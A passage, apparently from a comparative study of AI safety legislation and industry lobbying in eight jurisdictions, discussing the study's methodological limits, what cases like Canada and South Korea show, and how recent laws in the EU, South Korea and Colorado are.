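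The eight cases are also not independent. Brazil's jurists could draw on the EU's draft, the same American companies lobby nearly everywhere, and Washington has put pressure on several of these governments at once. Prabhakar and colleagues compare a partly different set of eight jurisdictions. They warn that their sample is not representative, and they score only what policies provide on paper. The same limit applies here, since we can't tell from a binding duty how much lobbying a government faced or what it would have done without any.

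Eight cases can still refute strong claims. Canada has a ban on company donations and a broad lobbying register but no safety law, so those two rules are not enough to produce one. South Korea passed a safety law without such a register, so a register is not necessary. Close study of a single case can also show when a clause changed and who had asked for the change, as with the platform algorithms in Brazil. This works best where drafts and meeting records are public, which is a reason to study Canada more closely than Japan.

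The laws are also very new. The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and South Korea's promised grace period runs until at least January 2027. Colorado replaced its AI law before the duties took effect, so a "yes" in the last column could easily become a "no". If Korean ministers extend the grace period again, companies will gain another delay without a vote in the Assembly.
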